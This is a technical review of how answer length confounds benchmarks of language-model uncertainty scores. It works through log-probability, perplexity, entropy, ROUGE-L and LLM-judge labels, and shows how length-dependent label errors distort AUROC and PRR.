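# Response length as a confounder in tests of language model uncertainty scores

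## How uncertainty scores are tested and where length enters

Language models often state false answers as fluently as true ones. To catch some of the false ones, researchers give each answer an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system can then withhold its most uncertain answers or send them to a person for checking. To compare the many ways of computing such a score, researchers have a model answer questions with known solutions. People, a formula or another language model then give each answer a correctness label, right or wrong, and researchers measure how well each score separates the answers labelled wrong from those labelled right.

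Answer length affects this procedure at two points. Many scores rise or fall as an answer grows, whether or not the answer is true, and some labelling rules mark long answers wrong more often than short ones. When both happen, length is a confounder, because it affects both the score and the label and makes them look related. A score may then do well in the test because it tracks length.

The methods discussed here judge single answers to single questions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They call these methods mature and well benchmarked, with failure modes that researchers increasingly understand, while attention shifts to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

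*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses a typical test set-up. It draws roughly 3,600 to 4,150 questions from each of three collections of factual questions (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD) and asks them of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model writes one answer per question at a low temperature, a setting that keeps it close to its likeliest words, and this answer gets the label. The model also writes ten more varied answers at a higher temperature, for the scores that need several. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation* that short factual questions are popular because they help test whether a model can retrieve facts and do not demand a very strong model, but that the reference answers are imprecise and the labels approximate. Most of the studies that swap one kind of label for another use small models, with 7 to 9 billion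 parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of their effects may not carry over to current systems.

### One question, three answers

Take the question "Who wrote the novel Frankenstein?", with the reference answer "Mary Shelley", and three possible answers:

- "Mary Shelley"
- "The author of the novel was Mary Shelley"
- "The author of the novel was Bram Stoker"

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This example treats each word as one token and uses invented probabilities. In the bare answer, the model gives "Mary" 0.5 and "Shelley" 0.9. In the two sentences, it gives 0.8 to each of the six opening words, "The author of the novel was". It then gives "Mary" 0.4 and the wrong name, "Bram", 0.5. Whichever surname follows gets 0.9.

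The sequence log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of these token probabilities. Its negative serves as an uncertainty score. The score is 0.80 for the bare name, 2.36 for the correct sentence and 2.14 for the wrong one. Every token has a probability below 1, so each one raises the score. The six opening words add a total of 1.34, even though they give no information about who wrote the book.

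A length-normalized score divides by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which gives 1.49 for the bare name, 1.34 for the correct sentence and 1.31 for the wrong one. The bare name is now the most uncertain of the three because its one doubtful token is half of the answer instead of an eighth. Mean token entropy is also an average, but it uses the model's whole distribution at each position, not only the probability of the token it wrote. The entropy is 0.94 where the model assigns 0.4 to "Mary", 0.5 to "Bram" and 0.1 to a third token, and zero where a single token has all the probability.

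*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) popularized semantic entropy, which is computed from several sampled answers to the same question. A second model groups the samples by meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups. If six of ten samples name Shelley and four name Stoker, the entropy based on simple counts is 0.67, and if all ten agree it is 0. But the usual formula weights each group by the summed sequence probabilities of its members, so the score again depends on length. Hidden-state scores are computed from the model's internal activations, for instance with a small classifier trained on labelled answers or by measuring the spread of the activations across samples.

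### From answer to label

For the label, a common formula is ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure that began as a way to grade summaries. It finds the longest run of words that answer and reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that run by the number of words in the answer gives precision; dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. ROUGE-L F1 balances the two, and it reduces to

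F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference).

The bare name scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The correct sentence contains the whole reference but scores 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The wrong sentence scores 0.

AUROC, the usual measure of success, requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong, so testers pick a threshold score and label everything below it wrong. The threshold determines whether the correct sentence is labeled right, and testers choose different ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier protocols, four of which set the ROUGE-L F1 threshold at 0.5, while others try a range from 0.1 to 1.0. *The Illusion of Progress* uses 0.3.

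| Answer | Words | Negative log-probability | Perplexity | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 2 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.0 | right | right |
| The author of the novel was Mary Shelley | 8 | 2.36 | 1.34 | 0.4 | right | wrong |
| The author of the novel was Bram Stoker | 8 | 2.14 | 1.31 | 0 | wrong | wrong |

Even at the lower threshold of 0.3, a correct answer still fails if it is long enough. With a two-word reference, a correct twelve-word sentence scores 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29.

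An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* uses GPT-4o-mini to sort answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and then counts refusals as wrong. An accurate judge would mark both answers that name Shelley as correct, since the extra words don't change the meaning. Santilli and colleagues gave their human annotators a similar rule, which allowed extra detail if it did not contradict the reference.

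### Counting pairs

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 1 when every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and 0.5 is chance level. If each wrong answer is paired with each right one, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A real test uses one answer to each of several thousand questions, but three answers are enough to show the counting.

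Under the true labels, only the Stoker sentence is wrong, so there are two pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The negative log-probability correctly ranks the Stoker sentence (2.14) above the bare name (0.80) but ranks it below the correct sentence (2.36). With one of the two pairs ranked correctly, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. If the same answers are labeled using ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5, both sentences count as wrong and only the bare name counts as correct. Both sentences have a higher negative log-probability than the bare name, so the AUROC is 1.

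The model, its answers and its probabilities are the same in both cases. The log-probability scores better under the faulty labels because the mislabeled answer is long, and this measure happens to assign high uncertainty to long answers. This is shared length bias: both the uncertainty score and the errors in the correctness labels depend on length. A word count used as an uncertainty score gets 0.75 under the true labels, where the two sentences tie, and 1 under the faulty ones, compared with 0.5 and 1 for the log-probability. Perplexity gets 0 both times, since it ranks the bare name as the most doubtful answer, so the label error widens its gap to the log-probability from 0.5 to 1. Three invented answers can't show how large such effects are in practice, or whether they usually raise or lower the result for perplexity.

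Some studies report the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. The tester discards answers one after another, the most uncertain first, and follows the average quality of what remains. In the example, the negative log-probability throws out the correct sentence first, so the share of right answers falls from two thirds to a half; an ideal ranking would throw out Stoker and raise the share to one. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, define the ratio through the areas under these curves:

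PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) ÷ (area for the ideal order − area for random order).

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is the share of the ideal ranking's gain over a random ranking that an uncertainty score obtains. PRR accepts graded quality, so it suits translation and summaries and doesn't require a threshold for correctness. It does not correct for a quality measure that itself depends on length.

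### From machine translation to question answering

Machine translation researchers were the first to encounter the length effect. A translation system ranks candidate translations by probability. Because a candidate's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, long candidates tend to score low and the system favours short ones. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) addresses this bias. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) lists the standard corrections: dividing the log-probability by sentence length, dividing it by an adjustable power of the length, or adding a small reward for every word. Perplexity is based on the first of these. *Penalizing Length* (2025) documents a length bias in learned models that estimate translation quality, and finds that the bias is smaller when the models are trained to predict errors per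 unit of length.

Response length may also affect the correctness labels, not just the uncertainty scores. This problem emerged because papers on uncertainty in question answering were reporting inconsistent and sometimes contradictory results. In *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, Santilli, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested scores under two protocols from the literature, one that labels answers by text overlap and one that uses an LLM judge. They traced the conflicting conclusions to response length. Labels based on overlap made scores that respond to length, such as sequence probability, look better than they were. This workshop paper, which also appeared under the title *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks*, was the first to describe the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues worked on faulty labels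 in parallel, and the 2025 study by Santilli and colleagues added a proof and a much larger comparison.

### Three reasons why long answers count as wrong

A link between response length and error can arise in three ways, which need to be handled differently. Such a link is not necessarily a flaw in the test.

The labelling rule may penalize length. ROUGE-L F1, for example, marks the sentence about Shelley as incorrect because it is long, even though its answer is right.

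The model may also really write more when it is wrong. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) asked 14 models for answers as short as possible, on questions whose reference answers have at most three words, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. For example, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear (the reference is "Bunny costumes"). The verbose answers did worse, by 27.61 percent on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, and had higher uncertainty scores on all five datasets. The study scored answers by recall, which extra words cannot lower, so the labelling rule cannot have produced the gap in performance. However, the verbose and concise answers belong to different questions, and the questions that drew verbose answers may have been harder.

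The remaining reason is question difficulty, which can cause both a long answer and an error. Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy fell somewhat with length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They attribute this to complex problems needing longer chains of reasoning, which leave more room for mistakes. They found almost no such link in translation, where the source sentence largely fixes the length of the output, and in summaries quality rose slightly with length. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models write longer solutions to harder competition problems. In Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length also predicts errors, most strongly in open-ended mathematics. Labels cannot explain that pattern, because the paper grades by exact match on the final number or option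 letter. Difficulty does not seem to fully explain the link between length and errors either. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, find that the length of a model's written reasoning signals errors even after they adjust for problem difficulty.

Only the labelling rule that penalizes length creates a pure artefact of the test, and correcting the labels removes that part of the association between length and error. If models give longer answers when they are wrong, or if hard questions draw long answers, then length is evidence of error and would remain so under perfect labels. A score that relies on length may still suit a user who only wants to know which answers to check.

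But such a user could count tokens with almost no computation, so a paper proposing a score that needs ten samples or access to hidden states should show what the score adds. Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline, which uses answer length as the uncertainty score, alongside any new method, because a method that fails to beat this baseline provides no evidence that it measures anything other than length. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) observe that incorrect reasoning is often longer, and report their results both with and without controlling for length. One way to control for length is the length-controlled AUROC, which compares only answers of equal or similar length. In the Frankenstein example, the two sentences are the only such pair, and the negative log-probability ranks them in the wrong order.

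## Why scores and correctness labels change with length

The Frankenstein answers are one small example of length changing a score and a label. The formulas produce the same effects in answers of any length. The formula a tester picks determines whether a score or a label rises or falls as answers get longer.

### Sums grow with every token

Suppose a model gives every token of its answer a probability of 0.8. A 3-token answer then has a sequence probability of 0.51 and a negative log-probability of 0.67. A 15-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.035 and a negative log-probability of 3.35, five times as high, even though the probability per token is the same. The longer answer would score 0.67 only if each token had a probability of about 0.956.

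Translation researchers encountered this effect as a search problem. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* describes the log-probability of the empty translation as a budget. The model assigns some probability to stopping before it writes a word, and in the paper's example this gives the empty translation a log-probability of −10.1. Each token of a non-empty translation lowers its log-probability, and if the total falls below −10.1, the translation ranks behind the empty one. The correct translation, a nine-word sentence about Olympic rowing, falls below −10.1 by the third step.

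A narrow search hides the problem because it keeps only the few best partial translations at each step and discards the empty one early. When the researchers widened the search from 10 candidates to 1,000 in a Russian–English system, 37.3 percent of the outputs were empty. BLEU, a word-overlap measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. Dividing the log-probability by length raised it to 25.3, and adding a fixed reward for each word raised it to 25.7. A translation system compares candidates for one sentence, whereas a test of uncertainty scores compares answers to different questions, but in both cases each extra token lowers the summed log-probability.

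Entropies computed from sequence probabilities also depend on length. The entropy over whole answers is the sum of the expected entropies at each position, so an average of 0.3 per position gives 0.9 for 3 tokens and 4.5 for 15. Malinin and Gales (2020) made this point for translation and speech recognition in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, and divided all their measures by length to compensate. This usually helped. For one measure based on sequence probability, the prediction-rejection ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.47 on English–German news and from 0.27 to 0.67 on recordings of meetings. Part of that gain may come from how quality was measured, since the speech test counts errors per reference word, which suits a score per token better than a sum.

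Length affects semantic entropy through the group weights. Suppose one sample reads "Mary Shelley" and another reads "The author of the novel was Bram Stoker". Weighting the two groups by sample count gives them equal weight and an entropy of 0.69. Their sequence probabilities are 0.45 and 0.12, because the six opening words reduce the sentence's probability by about three quarters. Scaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.79 and 0.21, and the entropy drops to 0.51. The model then looks more certain of Shelley, but only because the other name came in a longer sentence.

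An entropy can also shrink as answers grow. Santilli and colleagues write naive entropy, which skips the grouping by meaning, as a sum of −p log p over the samples, where p is a sample's sequence probability. That term peaks when p is 0.37 and shrinks as p drops further. A 3-token sample with a probability of 0.8 per token contributes 0.34, while a 15-token sample with the same probability per token contributes 0.12. If a tester instead estimates entropy by averaging −log p over the samples, the same two cases give 0.67 and 3.35. The direction of the length effect therefore depends on how the tester computes the entropy.

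Scores that compare the text of several samples without using probabilities can also depend on length. If two samples agree at each word with probability 0.95, independently of the other words, they match completely in 86 percent of cases at 3 words and 46 percent at 15. Malinin and Gales suspect this kind of bias in measures that compare the wording of whole outputs, because long outputs have more places to differ. Comparing meanings instead of words should help, but Vashurin and colleagues point out that many of the models used to measure similarity were trained on shorter texts and may be less reliable on long ones.

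### Averages can fall with length

Dividing a summed score by the number of tokens removes the growth that comes from adding up equal terms, but a length effect remains when the tokens differ in difficulty, as they nearly always do.

Consider an answer with one doubtful token, the name or date that decides whether it is right, and padding that the model finds easy. Write d for the negative log-probability of the doubtful token, b for that of each easy token and L for the number of tokens. The average is then

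b + (d − b) ÷ L.

When the doubtful token is less probable than the padding tokens, the average negative log-probability per token falls towards that of the padding as the answer grows. If the doubtful token has a probability of 0.4 and every other token has 0.95, lengthening the answer from 3 tokens to 15 lowers its perplexity from 1.40 to 1.12 but raises its summed negative log-probability from 1.02 to 1.63. The model is equally unsure of the deciding fact in both answers, but the longer one looks less uncertain when measured by perplexity and more uncertain when measured by the sum.

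Averages may also fall because later tokens are easier to predict, since grammar, the wording of the question and the words already written narrow down what can come next. In the Frankenstein example, the surname was easier to predict than the first name. If most of the uncertainty is near the start, a longer answer will tend to have a lower average even when it contains no padding. Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity and mean token entropy fell with length in translation, summaries and school mathematics.

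An answer's average can instead stay level or rise when the answer grows by adding new facts, because each fact adds a new doubtful token. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity rises with length for one of the two models and falls for the other.

Dilution matters most when a single token makes the answer wrong. If the model's probability for that token drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the summed score rises by 2.20 at any length. The average rises by 0.73 for a 3-token answer but only 0.15 for a 15-token one, and ordinary variation in the other fourteen tokens can easily hide a change that small.

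Malinin and Gales may have seen this effect in a test of detecting input in the wrong language. They gave French sentences to ten English–German translation models, which tended to copy the French with high confidence. For their best measure of disagreement among the models, the AUROC for separating French and English input fell from 0.88 to 0.80 when they divided by length. They suggest as a likely reason that a long copy has a greater chance of containing a token that the models fail to copy, and that averaging hides the sharp disagreement at that token. The same models showed no such loss with German input.

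### How long a correct answer may be

The length effect in ROUGE-L F1 can be worked out exactly for a correct answer that contains the reference. Let the reference have R words and the answer L words, and let the answer include the whole reference in order. The longest shared run is then R words, so the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2R ÷ (L + R).

This expression does not depend on whether the other L − R words are true. For a threshold t, the answer passes as long as L is at most R × (2 − t) ÷ t, which is 3R at a threshold of 0.5 and about 5.7R at 0.3.

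| Threshold | Limit on answer length | Reference of 1 word | Reference of 2 words | Reference of 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3R | 3 words | 6 words | 15 words |
| 0.3 | 5.7R | 5 words | 11 words | 28 words |
| 0.1 | 19R | 19 words | 38 words | 95 words |

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that a model, asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so L = 12, R = 1 and F1 is 2 ÷ 13, or about 0.15. The answer therefore counts as wrong at both common thresholds, 0.3 and 0.5. "It was published in 1813" would score 0.33, which passes only the lower threshold.

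This rule works worst on short factual questions, because their references often have only one or two words. The prompt can make this worse. Santilli and colleagues, following an earlier protocol, asked their models for "a single brief but complete sentence", which easily exceeds six words. They also found that the best threshold varies by task and depends heavily on how wordy the answers are. This follows from the formula, since each threshold sets a fixed limit on the ratio of answer length to reference length.

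Lowering the threshold lets more long answers pass, but short wrong answers that share words with the reference still pass too. *The Illusion of Progress* describes a model that answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes even at the stricter threshold. The same wrong number in an eight-word sentence, "Season 14 of Grey's Anatomy has 23 episodes", gets an F1 of 0.2 and fails. The rule can therefore reject long correct answers and accept short wrong ones.

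The penalty was large for one of the two models in that paper, Mistral 7B. When the prompt included an instruction to be brief but no example answers, ROUGE-L marked 7.8 percent of the model's NQ-Open answers correct, while the LLM judge marked 39.0 percent correct. With five example answers of one or two words in the prompt, the figures were 20.9 and 35.8 percent. The narrower gap fits the formula, since short examples encourage short answers.

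ROUGE-L can also mark more answers correct than the judge does. For Llama 3.1 8B with examples on SQuAD, ROUGE-L marked 22.0 percent correct and the judge marked 18.3 percent. This difference can come from accidental matches like the one on episodes, but not from a penalty on long answers.

### Recall and the opposite bias in summaries

The formula for ROUGE-L recall does not include the length of the answer. Any answer that contains the whole reference in order gets a recall of 1, so the *Pride and Prejudice* sentence passes even at the strictest threshold.

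The drawback is that extra words never lower recall. The answer "1811, 1812, 1813, 1814 or 1815" to the same question also has a recall of 1, although it only lists guesses. Its F1 is 0.29, which is below both common thresholds. Santilli and colleagues warn about this weakness and find that recall agrees less well with human annotators than LLM judges do. Recall removes the penalty on long correct answers, but long wrong answers still have more chances to include the reference by accident.

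*How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) traces how F1 came into use for summaries. Until about 2015, researchers compared summaries of a fixed length, and recall was the standard measure. Neural systems then began to produce summaries of varying length, and a 2016 paper proposed F1 because recall favours long summaries. Other researchers adopted F1 without much discussion.

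For summaries, however, F1 often favours the longer text. Adding a word raises F1, on average, if the word's chance of matching the reference is greater than half the current F1. A short answer that already contains the whole reference has no words left to match, so each addition lowers its score. The reference for a news summary has dozens of words, and if the summary's F1 is 0.4, adding a word raises the score on average as long as its chance of matching is above one in five.

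Sun and colleagues observed both parts of this pattern when they varied the length of news summaries from the same systems. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually, with no gains beyond about 100 words. Most systems at the time wrote summaries in the range where F1 was still rising. Even summaries made of randomly picked sentences gained about 5 points out of 100 when their length increased from 43 to 85 words. Recall kept rising with length for every system, including the random one.

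In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) extended the check to 14 measures of summary quality. They compared summaries only where the source articles and the references had similar lengths, and most measures still gave longer summaries higher scores. Longer summaries might be better, so Guo and Vosoughi also shuffled the summaries among articles to break the link between each summary and its reference. The effect of length became weaker but remained for several measures. For ROUGE-L on a set of how-to articles, a ten-percentile increase in summary length added 1.17 points out of 100 before shuffling and 0.61 after.

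BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words rather than the words themselves, showed the opposite pattern after shuffling, with longer summaries getting lower scores. A tester therefore can't reuse a length correction from summaries on short answers, or from one measure on another, without checking whether length raises or lowers the scores there.

### Labels for answers with many claims

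Word overlap with one short reference is a poor way to judge whether an answer of several paragraphs is correct. Testers usually look for individual errors instead, and must then decide how many errors make the whole answer wrong.

The strictest rule marks an answer wrong if any claim in it is wrong. If each of n claims is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong label is

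1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being false (p = 0.05), and one false claim is enough for an answer to be labeled wrong, then an answer with 5 claims has a 23 percent chance of being labeled wrong, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64 percent chance. At 14 claims, an answer is more likely to be labeled wrong than right, even though 95 percent of the model's claims are true.

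Independence is a strong assumption. If one mistake leads to others, errors cluster in fewer answers, and the chance of at least one error grows more slowly with length than the formula implies. In the extreme case where an answer's claims are either all true or all false, the chance is 5 percent at every length. If the model instead becomes less accurate later in an answer, the chance grows faster than the formula implies.

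In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) apply the any-error rule to RAGTruth. RAGTruth is a collection of answers, summaries and short texts in which people marked every passage that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. A response counts as wrong if it contains even one marked passage, and responses average 194 tokens.

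Unlike the ROUGE-L penalty, this rule can produce a length effect even when every marked error is real. It suits a user who needs an answer with no errors. For a user who wants to know how far to trust each claim, it makes a long answer look worse than an equally accurate short one. The rule also resembles a summed score in form, because the chance that all n claims are true is a product of n probabilities, just as sequence probability is a product over tokens.

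For long encyclopedia-style answers, Agnimo and colleagues use a label that moves in the opposite direction. A language model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32, capped at 1. The quality measure F1@32 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in ROUGE-L F1.

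The table applies both rules to answers in which 95 percent of the claims are supported on average. The F1@32 column uses the expected number of supported claims.

| Claims | Chance of at least one error | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.97 |

To compute AUROC, Agnimo and colleagues count an answer as an error when its F1@32 is below 0.5. Under this rule, the typical 5-claim answer is an error and the 20-claim answer is not, whereas under the any-error rule the 20-claim answer is more likely to be an error. An answer with fewer than 11 claims can't reach 0.5, so it counts as an error even if every claim is supported. An uncertainty score that only rose with length would therefore tend to look useful under the any-error rule and worse than chance under F1@32, even though the model's claims are equally reliable in both cases.

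## How label errors that follow length distort AUROC

When a labelling rule marks long answers as incorrect, the effect on a score's AUROC depends on which answers get the wrong label and whether the score ranks them high or low. Santilli and colleagues derive this effect in an appendix, first for label errors unrelated to the uncertainty score and then for errors related to it.

### Four kinds of pairs

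Each pair of answers behind an AUROC has one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. Either label can be mistaken, so there are four kinds of pairs. Let P be the share of answers labelled right that truly are right, N the share of answers labelled wrong that truly are wrong, and A the true AUROC, which perfect labels would give. The measured AUROC is how often the answer labelled wrong has the higher uncertainty score, averaged over the four kinds of pairs and weighted by how common each kind is.

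| Answer labelled right is truly | Answer labelled wrong is truly | Share of pairs | How often the answer labelled wrong scores higher, if errors are independent of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | P × N | A |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − P) × N | 0.5 |
| right | right | P × (1 − N) | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | (1 − P) × (1 − N) | 1 − A |

The shares in the third column hold for any labels and any score. The last column depends on the assumption that mislabelled answers have the same distribution of scores as correctly labelled ones, both among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones. Each pair in the two middle rows then has a 50% chance of counting as correctly ranked, because both answers are truly right or both are truly wrong. In the last row both labels are swapped, so a correct ranking counts as a mistake.

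The paper writes TPR for P, which is usually called precision, and TNR for N, the negative predictive value. But TPR normally means the share of truly right answers that the labeller accepts, and TNR means the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects. Putting the usual rates into the formula will give a wrong result.

### Errors unrelated to the score

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

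measured AUROC = 0.5 + (P + N − 1) × (A − 0.5).

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved the same linear relation for a general family of label errors. The factor P + N − 1 is the same for every score in the test, so as long as it is positive, a score with a higher true AUROC also has a higher expected measured AUROC. Santilli and colleagues state this condition as TPR × TNR > FPR × FNR, where FPR and FNR are 1 − P and 1 − N. This simplifies to P + N > 1, and if P + N falls below 1, the ranking reverses.

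Independent label errors bias AUROC and preserve only the expected order of the scores. With P = 1 and N = 0.71, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 has an expected measured AUROC of 0.71. A true lead of 0.05 between two scores shrinks to less than 0.04, which chance can more easily hide. Santilli and colleagues loosely call AUROC under independent errors "noisy but unbiased" in their main text, but they acknowledge the bias in their appendix.

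Random label errors pull AUROC toward 0.50, so they lower it most for good uncertainty scores. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) calculate that if 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, a perfect uncertainty score has a measured AUROC of 0.90, while a score with an AUROC of 0.50 stays there.

Comparisons between models are less safe than comparisons between scores, even when the label errors are independent, because the share of correct labels among answers labelled right, and among those labelled wrong, depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a labeller rejects 40 percent of right answers at random and makes no other mistakes. For a model that is right half the time, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, most of the answers labelled wrong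 are actually right, and the same 0.80 is measured as 0.62. The more accurate model's uncertainty score therefore looks worse, although the two scores are equally good.

### Short and long answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half of them short and half long, and half of each group are correct. Length then has a true AUROC of 0.50. The labeller labels every short answer correctly but marks 80 percent of the correct long answers wrong, much as ROUGE-L F1 does when a correct sentence exceeds its length limit.

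| Answers | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short, truly right | 250 | 0 |
| Short, truly wrong | 0 | 250 |
| Long, truly right | 50 | 200 |
| Long, truly wrong | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

Long answers make up 450 of the 700 answers labelled wrong (64 percent) and 50 of the 300 labelled right (17 percent). With two lengths and ties counted as half, the AUROC of length is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.74.

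Suppose a useful score has a true AUROC of 0.80 and no relation to length. The label errors are independent of this score, so the formula applies. Every answer labelled right is truly right, so P is 1, and N is 500 ÷ 700, or 0.71. The score's measured AUROC is also 0.71, which is lower than the word count's, even though the word count contains no information about truth.

If the same 200 errors were spread evenly, so that the labeller rejected 100 right short answers and 100 right long ones, half of each labelled group would be long and the AUROC of length would return to 0.50. The useful score's AUROC would stay at 0.71, because P and N would not change. The errors lower the useful score's AUROC by 0.09 in both cases, but they raise that of length by 0.24 only when they all fall on long answers. Comparing answers only with others of the same length would also return the AUROC of length to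 0.50.

The two labellers score the same on the usual measures of quality. Each agrees with the truth on 800 of 1,000 answers, accepts none of the wrong answers and accepts 60 percent of the right ones. A tester therefore can't use overall agreement to identify which labeller reverses the ranking.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in accuracy between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely followed those of the reference and the other's did not. Here the labels are the reference test, and their errors closely follow length but not the useful score.

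### How far the second case is proved

Santilli and colleagues use the same four kinds of pairs to analyse errors that are correlated with the score. Suppose that the lower an answer's uncertainty score, the more likely the labeller is to mark it right by mistake. They assume that, in every kind of pair, the answer labelled wrong then has the higher uncertainty score more often than it would under independent errors. They conclude that the measured AUROC is higher than the true one, and that it is lower if the correlation runs the other way.

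Label errors that follow length can raise the measured AUROC and still leave it below the true AUROC, so the conclusion about overestimates does not follow. Compared with independent errors, they raise the measured AUROC if the answer labelled wrong gets the higher score more often in every kind of pair. But for any score better than chance, independent errors give a value below the true AUROC. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.80 and also rises slightly with length. With the labels from the example, suppose it ranks the answer labelled wrong higher in 82 percent of pairs where that answer truly is wrong, and in 58 percent of pairs where both answers are truly right. The measured AUROC is then 0.71 × 0.82 + 0.29 × 0.58, or 0.75, which is more than the 0.71 expected from independent errors but less than 0.80.

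AUROC overrates a score only if the gain from correlated label errors exceeds the general pull towards 0.5. A score with no real information already has an AUROC of 0.5, so any gain is an overestimate, which is why length does so well in the example. The conclusion about underestimates is safer because both effects lower the AUROC of a score that is better than chance.

The other weak point is the assumption that the dependence has the same direction in every kind of pair. Suppose a labeller mislabels 40 percent of long answers, right and wrong alike, which again makes 200 errors. It accepts 100 wrong long answers and rejects 100 right ones, so each labelled group is still half long. Length, used as the score, therefore keeps its true AUROC of 0.50, even though all the errors fall on long answers. The useful score's AUROC drops to 0.68. The claim by Santilli and colleagues that any bias shared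 by score and labels distorts AUROC is therefore too strong. Their expansion into four kinds of pairs holds for every distribution, but to find the direction of the distortion, we have to know what the labeller gets wrong. This is fairly clear for ROUGE-L F1 on short factual questions, because its length penalty can only reject long answers. Recall can err in the other direction, by accepting long wrong answers.

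Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that label errors can leave the best possible ranking unchanged even when the error rate varies from case to case. Their result assumes that errors are most common in truly uncertain cases, as when human annotators make more mistakes on hard questions, and that the difference between the two error rates meets a technical condition. A length penalty breaks the first assumption. In the example, a long answer with a 90 percent chance of being right is labeled "right" only 18 percent of the time, less often than a short answer with a 20 percent chance of being right. Even the ideal ranking would then get a lower AUROC than one that puts long answers last. The result also covers only the best possible ranking, whereas a benchmark compares imperfect scores.

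Real labels seem to have errors that depend on the scores. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compares the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic labels, using answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Poor automatic labels usually lowered the AUROC of the best score. For Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.79 to an average of 0.42. But for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of the entropy of sampled answers, the worst score under human labels, rose from 0.67 to an average of about 0.96. Label errors independent of the scores could not have caused this rise, because they only move an AUROC above 0.5 towards chance or, when the labels are very bad, below it. The study did not test whether length caused the rise, and individual figures are noisy because there were only 100 answers for each model and dataset.

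Ilia and Aziz also found that labellers that agreed with people about equally well, as measured by F1, could produce quite different rankings of the scores. The example shows how this can happen. Its labeller has an F1 of 0.75, above the 0.7 that Ilia and Aziz require of a good labeller.

### Why more questions do not help

The formulas depend on shares of answers, not on the number of questions. If a test grows tenfold and the labeller keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, P, N and the share of long answers in each labelled group stay the same. Length still has an AUROC of 0.74 and the useful score 0.71. A larger test narrows the margin of error around these values but doesn't bring them closer to the correct values of 0.50 and 0.80.

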